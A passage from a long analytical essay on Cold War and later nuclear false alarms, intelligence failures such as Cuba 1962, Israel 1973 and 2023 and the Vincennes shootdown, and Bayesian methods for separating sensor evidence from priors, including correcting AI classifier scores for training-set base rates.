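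If Gates's account is accurate, Brzezinski was told the number of missiles first and learned only later that no sensor had detected them. That is a good argument for sending the sensor evidence along with the conclusion. The account is second-hand, though, and its date may be wrong. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but the hour and the sudden changes in the missile count would also fit the alarm of June 1980.

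Other records cast some doubt on Brown's account. According to a later National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account of a confident rejection in under six minutes. Brown also assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but PBS reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, so his timings deserve some caution. The accounts agree on the main point, that the satellites and radars exposed the error.

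The exact cause remains uncertain. According to the National Security Archive, test software somehow transferred its data to the live display, and newspapers distorted this by blaming someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure after months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had gone wrong.

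Brown had told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. The following March, test data was mistaken for real data twice, in different ways. In the first case, described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised the second error at once, partly because the organisers had told everyone about the test 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open. Knowing that a test is under way, which is a different kind of evidence from sensor data or judgements of Soviet intentions, can explain an alarm better than either.

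### June 1980: missiles made of 2s

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the incident, describes this sequence. SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

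*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's count then jumped to 200 and that a figure of 2,020 appeared six minutes after the first false display. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. Soon it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

A faulty chip was the likely cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it didn't show the false numbers, and NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending to the other command posts.

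Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts rejected the warning within minutes: the sensors showed no missiles, the displays at different posts disagreed, and the numbers did not follow the pattern expected from a missile launch. Only the third involves plausibility, and only in the narrow sense of how missiles behave. An officer could find it odd that 220 missiles had landed unnoticed without having any view about what Moscow wanted.

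The June 1980 false alarm is probably the closest historical case to a trial of separate reporting. Brown told Carter that the boards showing the computer's output also showed the sensor indications, so duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. But while satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four main command posts, BMEWS data went only to NORAD, so SAC could not check NORAD's figures for intercontinental missiles against the BMEWS data.

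Good evidence did not prevent every unnecessary action. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, a defensible rule because starting engines does little harm and bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening. Because the conference triggered the flight, a better probability estimate would not have prevented it.

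Three days later NORAD tried to reproduce the fault and succeeded, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Afterwards SAC told its duty officer to first compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's data under most conditions. NORAD also changed its line-checking message, which had looked like an attack warning with the numbers set to zero.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be true, because Soviet officers could see American forces preparing for war but, unlike American officers, could not check the American sensors. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

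### September 1983: five missiles are too few

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported the launch of one American intercontinental missile, followed by four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds towards the satellites had triggered the false reports. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, judged the alarm false.

The political background made the alarm easier to believe, and anyone in Moscow who based a prior probability of an attack on that month's news would have set it high. Yuri Andropov, who was Soviet leader by the time of the alarm, had told KGB officers in 1981 that international tension had never been so acute, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very poor.

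Petrov gave two main reasons for his decision over the years. The reported attack seemed too small, because he had learned to expect a massive first strike, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had been on duty for only about a year. His emphasis varied between interviews. In a 1999 interview with *The Washington Post*, he stressed the five missiles and a "funny feeling in my gut", and also mentioned that ground radars had detected nothing. In 2013 he told the BBC that the alert had looked suspiciously strong. The computer had given it the highest reliability rating, and he doubted that a target could have passed all 28 or 29 levels of checks. He also recalled that other operators had registered no missiles, although the rules required him to go by the computer.

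He was also inconsistent about how sure he had been. In the 1999 account, he decided after about five minutes that the reports were probably false. In 2013 he put the odds at 50-50 and said he knew he had been right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. Other people's accounts differ on whether he held the warning back while he waited for confirmation or phoned his superiors to report a malfunction. Small differences in his own accounts are unsurprising, since he was recalling a frightening night 16 and 30 years later, after journalists had made him famous for it.

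An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and ground radars cannot detect it until it rises above their horizon. If Petrov made up his mind after five minutes, the radars could not yet have detected a real attack, so the lack of a radar detection was almost no evidence of a false alarm, though it became strong evidence later. In the first minutes he had to rely on one type of sensor, his opinion of that sensor, and his idea of what an American attack would look like.

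Petrov's early judgement rested largely on plausibility, and sensors later confirmed it. He doubted the satellites, and he doubted that an American attack would be so small. Both doubts lowered the likelihood ratio without changing the prior probability of an attack. Neither required him to believe that the Americans would not attack, so he could have reasoned the same way even if he had believed every word of Andropov's speech.

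The earlier example with five missiles suggests how useful his reasoning was. In that example, the alarm gave a 0.2% probability of attack on a quiet day. With a crisis prior of 1 in 1,000, the same alarm gives about 17%. If radars that would catch 99% of attacks then detect nothing, the probability falls to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they suggest why waiting was so valuable in 1983. They also suggest that an officer with a high prior could have been quite worried until the radars had had time to detect an attack.

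If Petrov really thought the odds were even, reporting a malfunction made sense only if he considered an accidental war much worse than a delayed response to a real attack.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Andøya range in northern Norway to study the aurora. Russian radar crews detected a large, fast-climbing rocket that resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. The detection was accurate, but it did not show whose rocket it was or what it was for.

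A lone missile could look like an attack because Russian planners thought the United States might begin one by exploding a single warhead at high altitude to blind Russia's radars before the main strike. A missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea could also hit Moscow within perhaps ten minutes, which left much less time than Petrov had. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian forces went on high alert for about eight minutes, then stood down when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down about 24 minutes after launch.

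How close this came to a real decision is disputed, since some Russian specialists suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode. Either way, comparing it with the 1983 alarm casts doubt on strategic plausibility as a safeguard. In 1983, Petrov thought that five missiles were too few for a nuclear attack, but in 1995 a single missile was credible under a different theory of how the Americans might begin one.

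A second type of sensor would only have confirmed that there was a rocket. Norway had told Russia about the launch by letter weeks earlier, but the letter never reached the radar crews. By contrast, the people watching the screens during the American test of 6 March 1980 had heard about it beforehand.

A similar alarm occurred in the United States on 3 October 1979. A radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the system reported it as a missile fired from a submarine off the coast. Odom took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he later told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

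### The five alarms compared

| Alarm | What people saw | Time available | Other evidence | Reasoning about the enemy | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, Moon | Strong radar echoes, top alarm level | 15 to 37 minutes by design | No impact predictions; no second sensor type | Khrushchev story, absent from official accounts | NORAD's check of the radar data |
| November 1979, test data | A realistic mass attack | Minutes for submarine missiles, about 30 for others | Satellites and radars working but silent | Perhaps low tension; the form of attack was credible | Officers at several command posts comparing displays with sensors |
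| June 1980, faulty chip | Random, changing missile counts | Same as 1979 | Sensors silent; displays disagreed | Only that the numbers made no sense as a launch | Command posts, confirmed by NORAD's commander |
| September 1983, sunlight | Five missile launches | About 30 minutes | Radars silent, but at first unable to see | Five missiles were too few | Petrov's judgement, then the radars |
| January 1995, research rocket | One real rocket | Perhaps 10 minutes | Launch notice that never arrived | One missile could precede a larger strike | Tracking of the rocket's course |

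The next table reconstructs the fused, separate and layered reports an AI adviser might have produced with the same information as the people on duty. Nobody had such reports at the time. The percentages for 1983 come from the invented example.

| Alarm | Fused report | Separate report | Layered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | One probability, very high if the system took the alarm level at face value | Strong echoes, no predicted impacts, nothing to confirm them | The same facts, with results for a calm and a tense period |
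| 1979 | Close to the prior if it used raw sensor data; close to certainty if it trusted NORAD's display | A mass attack on screen, with working satellites and radars showing nothing | The same facts, and a low probability on either prior |
| 1980 | A different and changing figure at each command post if it used NORAD's messages | Missile counts with no sensor data behind them | The same facts, and a low probability on either prior |
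| 1983 | Either 0.2% or 17% before the radars could see, depending on the prior | Five launches from one new type of satellite; radars not yet able to check | Both percentages, and the assumption that a real attack would be larger |
| 1995 | One probability, dominated by the prior and by whether anyone had entered the notice | A real rocket, course still uncertain | Results for a research launch and for a first shot, and what each would look like next |

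In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, the source of the adviser's data matters more than the choice between these formats. A fused system connected directly to the satellites and radars would have dismissed both alarms. A fused system that received only NORAD's processed messages would have repeated the error with a probability attached, and a separate report based on those messages would have been just as wrong. The format matters more in the 1983 and 1995 cases, when the sensor data were still inconclusive and a leader's view of the enemy could change the answer.

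A fused report might have led to the right conclusion in 1983 if its designers had shared Petrov's view of what an attack would look like, but they might equally have built in Andropov's fears of an attack.

### What a list of false alarms cannot show

An officer who never believed any warning would have been right in all five cases, and so would one who carefully checked every sensor. Their decisions would differ only during a real attack, and no country has yet detected a nuclear missile attack on itself. The five cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the same doubt would lead someone to dismiss a real attack.

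The false alarms don't show how often any of the reasons people gave for doubting a warning would lead them to dismiss a real attack. Dismissing warnings of only a few missiles would have worked in 1983 and 1995. How often it would fail depends on how likely an enemy is to start with a few, perhaps to kill the leadership or blind the radars, and false alarms provide no information about that. Requiring confirmation from sensors that haven't detected an attack is safer, because engineers can at least use test launches to estimate roughly how often those sensors detect missiles.

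Hart and Goldwater found that from January 1979 to June 1980 NORAD's sensors led to 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Only four incidents in that period went on to a threat assessment conference. GAO lists a fifth, for 6 June 1980, although Brown described only a display conference that day. These counts help show roughly how often false alarms occur, but precise rates deserve little weight when two official investigations disagree about such a closely studied week.

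Computer errors are less well documented. NORAD officials told the senators that computers or communications equipment might produce false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980. The public did not learn until 2012 of a six-second false display on 28 May 1980, and the National Security Archive published records of Odom's October 1979 call only in 2022. Soviet files may well contain records of other incidents.

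Famous cases are also unlikely to be typical. People write books about a lone officer who trusted his intuition, not about an alarm that someone resolved in 30 seconds by looking at another screen. The well-known stories therefore probably exaggerate how often intuition about the enemy prevented disaster, and the Khrushchev story suggests that some of this intuition was added to the accounts later.

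The outcomes of past false alarms also depended on luck. The National Security Archive summarises political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had happened to test missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been more tense. During a test, the satellites would have detected real launches. Officers would then have had to notice that a few real launches did not match hundreds of false ones, which is harder than noticing that the satellites had detected none.

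Repeated false alarms can change how people respond to the next one. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained after the November 1979 alarm of a "complacency" about handling false alarms. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let them cause people to ignore a real one. Some loss of trust is rational. After 3 June 1980, SAC had good reason to give less weight to missile counts that came only from NORAD's computer. It had no new reason to doubt the satellites, but a tired officer may not distinguish between the two sources.

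Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising bad data. They also asked, but could not answer, whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the false alarm.

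## When have beliefs about an adversary distorted the evidence?

In 1983, doubt about how the enemy would behave helped expose a false alarm. The same kind of doubt has led other governments to dismiss true warnings, and fear of an enemy has led people to see attacks that were not coming.

A belief about an adversary can cause errors in three ways. It can be false, so that people combine sound evidence with a wrong prior. It can also bias how they interpret the evidence, or which evidence they collect. Reporting the evidence separately from the prior helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

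### Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962), that the Soviet Union was sending so many weapons to Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. They recognised that medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but thought that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The first large pieces of missile equipment had probably landed in Cuba less than two weeks earlier.

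*CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, November 1962) reviewed the agency's performance. Analysts had thought Soviet missiles in Cuba unlikely because they believed that Moscow had never stationed ballistic missiles outside its own territory and that Soviet leaders would expect a dangerous American reaction if they tried. The second argument was reasonable, since the American reaction was in fact dangerous. The first was false, though nobody in Washington seems to have known it. Soviet archives later showed that the Soviet army had kept nuclear missiles in East Germany for some months in 1959.

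US intelligence had plenty of evidence that something unusual was happening. By late August, Soviet-bloc ships had made some 80 voyages to Cuba in six weeks. On 29 August, a U-2 spy plane photographed at least seven sites for anti-aircraft missiles. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still attributed the heavy shipping to trade. The CIA correctly identified an arms shipment, but compared it with the slow Soviet aid programmes for Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. Lehman thought the estimate gave too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. Even the comparison with Indonesia should have worried the analysts, because Soviet crews had just taken six submarines on war patrols there under nominal Indonesian command.

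However, no sighting of the missiles had reached Washington by 19 September, so analysts did not dismiss one. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible sighting report to 21 September. The estimate therefore suffered mainly from a wrong prior, and to a lesser extent from a biased reading of the build-up.

John McCone, the CIA's director, read the same build-up differently. On 10 September he cabled that such costly defences might be there to hide offensive missiles from American aircraft. He was right, but the anti-aircraft sites were weak evidence for his conclusion, because Moscow was supplying the same weapons to countries that got no ballistic missiles. If such sites always accompanied ballistic missiles, but also appeared in three out of four large programmes that were purely defensive, the likelihood ratio would be only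 1.33. That would raise a 5% chance of ballistic missiles to about 7%.

McCone's advantage was probably that he already considered Soviet missiles in Cuba plausible. He had raised the possibility on 10 August, before anyone had photographed the sites, arguing that Moscow could justify the missiles by pointing to American ones in Italy and Turkey.

The prior may also have affected what evidence was collected. When officials met at the White House on 10 September to plan more U-2 flights, nobody seems to have discussed ballistic missiles. One U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China, so they kept the flights away from known anti-aircraft sites, which surrounded the areas the Soviets had chosen for their ballistic missiles. Lehman calculated that 17 September was the earliest date a U-2 could have photographed missile equipment near San Cristóbal. The flight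 that found it took place on 14 October. Fear of losing another aircraft probably explains more of this delay than disbelief does, and bad weather added to it. But a government that thought missiles likely would have had a much stronger reason to take the risk.

Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the estimate, discussed its failure in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, notes that Kent defended the reasoning while pointing out many of the traps analysts fall into. Smith concludes that knowing about such traps is not enough to avoid them.

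### Israel, 1973 and 2023

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis came to call this belief "the conception". It was sound at first, because it was based on what Egyptian leaders themselves thought. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft, and the Israelis did not revise their view. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, blamed officers for clinging to it.

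By early October, Egyptian and Syrian forces had massed near the front lines, and King Hussein of Jordan had personally warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. Intelligence officers explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise and the Syrian ones as fear of an Israeli attack. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov wrote on 1 October that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass this on. Then Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria in a hurry, which an exercise did not explain. On 5 October, military intelligence still rated war unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

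Intelligence collection was also at fault. According to several historians, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, delayed switching on special listening devices in Egypt for fear of exposing them, while some of his superiors believed the devices were on. Those superiors could have mistaken the lack of intercepts for evidence against war.

Fifty years later, Israeli officers believed that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, wanted calm and could not mount a large invasion. Hamas launched one on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. The army's inquiries, released in February 2025, found that planners had expected a raid through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas used about 60 routes.

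Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman of *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan, which it codenamed Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but thought the scenario was imaginary. Officers thought the plan described what Hamas wanted to do, not what it could do. In the hours before the attack, Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones, but they had done this before without attacking. A panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman concluded in November 2025 that the army had held high-quality intelligence and failed to act on it.

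The belief that Hamas was deterred also affected what Israel listened to. The *Times* reported that the army's signals-intelligence unit had stopped monitoring Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year before the October 2023 attack because it considered this a waste of effort. This is a clearer case of biased collection than Cuba, where officials had other reasons to limit reconnaissance flights.

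### VRYAN, a computer model of Soviet weakness

Soviet leaders made the opposite error in the early 1980s, when they feared an American attack that nobody was planning. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had developed a computer model in the mid-1970s called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and began using it in 1979. The best public description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015 with passages blacked out.

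VRYAN had a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what all of them were, but they reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

The model combined all this into a rating of Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. Its experts thought that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, have a comfortable margin at 70, and be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45.

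As far as anyone outside knows, VRYAN's rating measured relative strength, not signs that the Americans were preparing to attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively stronger. Adding another 40,000 elements could have made the rating more precise without testing that assumption. In Bayesian terms, VRYAN supplied something like a prior, but an incomplete one, because nobody seems to have worked out what probability of attack corresponded to a rating of 45. A reader who saw 45 beside a danger line of 40 could easily have taken it for a warning.

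It is uncertain how much the Soviet leaders relied on the model. They reportedly received its results once a month. The Board suspected that the model appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers, but admitted that its influence on their thinking was "not clear". It found no evidence that they had tied the model to military plans. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) reports that early in 1981 the KGB used a computer program to produce an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That May, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The timing suggests that the estimate may have contributed to the alert, but Fischer regards the exact cause as unexplained, and Andropov may already have believed that the United States was preparing to attack.

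### Looking for signs of attack

RYAN, sometimes written VRYAN, was also the name of a worldwide effort to collect signs of an attack. In speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov told the KGB that its main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, but this order set no penalty for imagining such preparations.

KGB officers abroad had to watch, among other things, stocks in blood banks, the movement of gold on Wall Street and sales of fine jewellery and paintings. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, describe a catalogue from the mid-1980s with 292 indicators, some of them about activity around the White House car park. They also say that Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, complained that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. These reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for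 more. According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was imminent. Some suspected that their reports had contributed to Moscow's fears.

An invented example shows how much reporting only the alarming signs can distort a judgement. Suppose that each of the 292 indicators looks alarming in 2% of ordinary fortnights and in 6% of fortnights when an attack is being prepared, and that the indicators are independent. Each alarming indicator then has a likelihood ratio of 3. In an ordinary fortnight, about six will look alarming by chance. If officers report only those six, and Moscow multiplies their ratios, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 729. But the other 286 indicators looked normal, and each of those slightly lowers the odds. When all 292 are included, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 200.

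The KGB took a step towards fixing this in February 1983, when it told stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. In principle, this would supply the reports the calculation requires, but an officer who knew what his superiors feared had little reason to tell them that 286 things were normal.

Accurate observations could also mislead. In October 1983, Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London, both of which could be preparations for war. The Americans had tightened security because of the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, and the two governments were discussing the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony. Moscow needed to know how often such signs appear for other reasons, but a programme devoted to detecting preparations for nuclear attack was unlikely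 to collect that information.

### How dangerous was 1983?

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on alert. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general, reported that a Soviet air army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the American alert in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

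Miles (2020) disputes that war was close in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Most of the evidence for a near-war goes back to Gordievsky, whose story several later authors repeated. None of the KGB documents he published directly connects RYAN with Able Archer, and senior Soviet officials later denied knowing of the episode. Miles also argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. That is fair if he means that it was not yet a finished warning system, since the KGB created its special RYAN division only in July 1984 and serious East German collection began in 1985. But RYAN could still produce frightening reports before it was finished, because KGB officers had been receiving orders to look for signs of attack since 1981.

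The two sides even interpret the same remark by Andropov differently. In July 1981, he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He added that the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. Miles takes this as evidence that Andropov thought American leaders understood the risks. The National Security Archive calls the remark ominous, and includes his next words, "Maybe I am wrong". Miles's reading seems closer to what Andropov said, but the 1981 remark is weak evidence of what he believed by late 1983.

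There is fairly strong evidence of a general Soviet fear of surprise attack, but only weak evidence that Moscow was about to launch. The National Security Archive agrees that nothing shows an imminent launch. There is still a real possibility that air force commanders in East Germany and Poland could have escalated with little help from the Kremlin, particularly if the Americans had responded with their own alert.

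American analysts had a bias too. They knew that their government was not going to start a nuclear war, and in 1984 they "believe[d] strongly" that Soviet leaders did not fear one. They dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board criticised them for explaining away facts that did not fit and for writing confidently about Soviet intentions when they knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions.

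### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its officers knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

Recordings from the Vincennes's Aegis system, then the navy's most advanced radar and combat system, show that it correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed. But crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Once the crew expected an F-14 attack, they seem to have interpreted the readings to match. The captain had only a few minutes to decide and relied on their reports.

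This is a clear case of biased reading, which can remove most of the value of the evidence. Suppose that an attacking fighter would be descending 80% of the time and a departing airliner only 2% of the time. A reliable report of "descending" then has a likelihood ratio of 40. If the captain had thought there was a 10% chance that the aircraft was hostile, the report would raise it to 82%. Now suppose that an operator who expects an attack misreads 60% of aircraft that are not descending as descending, and so reports "descending" for 92% of fighters and about 61% of airliners. The ratio falls to about 1.5, so the report should raise the probability only to 14%, but a captain who doesn't know about the bias will still believe 82%.

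That gap is another form of double counting, because the operator's fear has already shaped the report that the captain then combines with the same fear.

### What separate reporting would change

Separate reporting makes a wrong prior easier to challenge, but does not correct it. The 1962 estimate stated its assumption about Soviet policy plainly, so McCone could dispute it from France, but his colleagues issued the estimate anyway. Separate reporting would have helped more if they had also stated a break-even prior, because readers could then have asked whether Moscow's past caution justified a lower figure.

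Separating sensor evidence from judgements of intent may not prevent a biased reading if those judgements have already shaped how the evidence was interpreted. The Vincennes had a machine that measured altitude independently of any beliefs about Iran, but the captain heard an interpretation from people who expected an attack. A display showing him the altitude and the word "climbing" might have prevented the mistake. An AI model that reads radar data and intelligence reports together could misread the radar data in the same way, then label its conclusion "sensor evidence". Its designers can test for this by giving it the same radar data with calm intelligence reports and then with alarming ones, and checking that the sensor score stays the same.

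Reporting sensor evidence separately from judgements of intent helps least when the collection itself is biased. An honest account of six alarming indicators is still misleading if it leaves out the 286 normal ones. It is also misleading to report that a listening device picked up nothing without mentioning that it was switched off. The report therefore needs to include what people looked for and did not find, and what they could not see. In early October 1962, for example, it would have been useful to write that no U-2 had photographed San Cristóbal since 29 August.

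### Discounting is usually right

Like the famous false alarms, these cases are unlikely to be typical, and they leave out the many times when a sceptical prior was right. American analysts had good reasons to distrust stories of missiles in Cuba. A CIA memo of July 1962, which Lehman quotes, noted that earlier U-2 flights had disproved recurring reports of missile bases there. Israel's military intelligence had also correctly dismissed the danger of war in the spring of 1973, when other officers were worried enough to raise readiness at considerable cost.

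Suppose an agency receives 200 implausible warnings and two are true. An analyst who dismisses them all will be right 99% of the time, but historians will write books about the two mistakes. Readers can't work out from those books how often the analyst was right.

This objection is strongest as a defence of the prior, because an event happening does not by itself show that analysts were wrong to give it a 5% chance. It is a much weaker defence of the other faults, which are visible whatever the outcome. The Vincennes crew would have misread a climbing aircraft even if it had been a fighter, and Zeira's listening devices would have been just as useless if Egypt had stayed at peace.

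Analysts who are right most of the time still have to decide what to do about an unlikely warning. The Board wanted analysts to give each serious explanation two weights, one for its probability and another for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In September 1962, an analyst could have put the chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba at 5% and still asked for a flight over San Cristóbal. The flight would have been justified if missing the missiles was more than 19 times as bad as flying and finding none.

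## What does an AI system's confidence figure contain?

A missile detector's "99%" may include a prior, even if nobody has given the detector intelligence about the adversary. The prior comes from the recordings engineers used to train the detector. Anyone reporting the sensor evidence separately must first remove that prior.

### The share of launches in the training data

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes, such as "launch" and "no launch". Engineers train it on labelled recordings and adjust it until its scores match how often the recordings are launches, so that about 99 of every 100 recordings with a score of 99% are launches. The score is therefore a posterior probability whose prior is the share of launches in the training set.

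Suppose a certain infrared pattern appears in 99 of every 10,000 launches and 1 of every 10,000 quiet recordings, a likelihood ratio of 99. If engineers train a classifier on 10,000 recordings of each kind, the pattern appears in 99 launches and 1 quiet recording, so a well-trained classifier gives it a 99% probability of being a launch. If they train on 10,000 launches and 990,000 quiet recordings, the pattern appears in 99 launches and 99 quiet recordings, so the classifier gives the same pattern a probability of 50%.

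Dividing out the training share recovers the evidence:

likelihood ratio = odds in the score ÷ odds of a launch in the training set

A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If half the training cases were launches, the training odds were 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 99. If only 1% were launches, the training odds were 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 99 × 99, or about 9,800. The table shows what a 99% score would mean in each case, assuming for simplicity that any launch would be an attack.

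| Launches in the training set | Likelihood ratio behind a score of 99% | Posterior at a prior of 1 in 100,000 | Posterior at a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 891 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1% | about 9,800 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 98,900 | 50% | 99% |

The display is right as it stands only in the bottom right-hand cell, where the real prior happens to equal the training share.

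Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described the problem in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). One of their examples was the case-control study, in which medical researchers deliberately recruit a far higher proportion of sick people than the general population contains. The standard correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives from Bayes' rule, multiplies each class's score by the class's new prior divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a system trained on equal numbers of launches and non-launches gives "launch" a 99% score, and the new prior for a launch is 1 in 100,000, then "launch" gets 0.99 × 0.00001 / 0.5, or about 0.00002, and "no launch" gets about 0.02. After rescaling, the probability of a launch is 0.1%, as in the table.

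Saerens and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate an unknown new base rate. The program averages its scores over the new cases, uses the average as the new prior, corrects the scores, and repeats this until the estimate stops changing. This is useful for a hospital with a steady stream of patients, but not for nuclear attack, because the new cases are all days without an attack and the estimate would fall towards zero. It would measure how common attacks have been in recent recordings, but the commander needs to know how likely one is now.

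The correction requires a number that the display doesn't show and that sometimes nobody has recorded. Launches are rare, so during training engineers often add extra examples of them or count each missed launch as several errors. Counting a miss ten times affects the scores in much the same way as including ten times as many launches. Rounding also loses information. A displayed "99%" could stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, a threefold range in the likelihood ratio, and a displayed "100%" can't be converted back at all.

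A plain alarm with a fixed cut-off has the same problem as a percentage, because the cut-off also assumes some prior. In an example in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020), the correct cut-off between two classes changes when one class becomes more common.

All of this assumes that only the base rate has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls that case "prior probability shift", in which the classes become more or less common but each class still looks the same. If an adversary builds a missile with a cooler exhaust, launches look different, and changing the prior will not correct the score. The assumption probably holds fairly well for a radar that watches the same test range every week, but it is much less reliable in the first hour of a war.

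### How speaker recognition reports evidence

Researchers who build programs to compare voices routinely keep the prior out of the output. In forensic work, a program can compare a suspect's voice with a recorded one, but it should not estimate how likely the suspect is to be guilty apart from the recording. NIST, the US standards institute, required every system in its 2024 speaker recognition evaluation to output a log-likelihood ratio for each comparison. This is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and it turns Bayes' rule into addition. The first section's sensor had a likelihood ratio of 9,900, which becomes 9.2, and a prior of 1 in 100,000 becomes −11.5. They add up to −2.3, which converts back to a probability of 9%.

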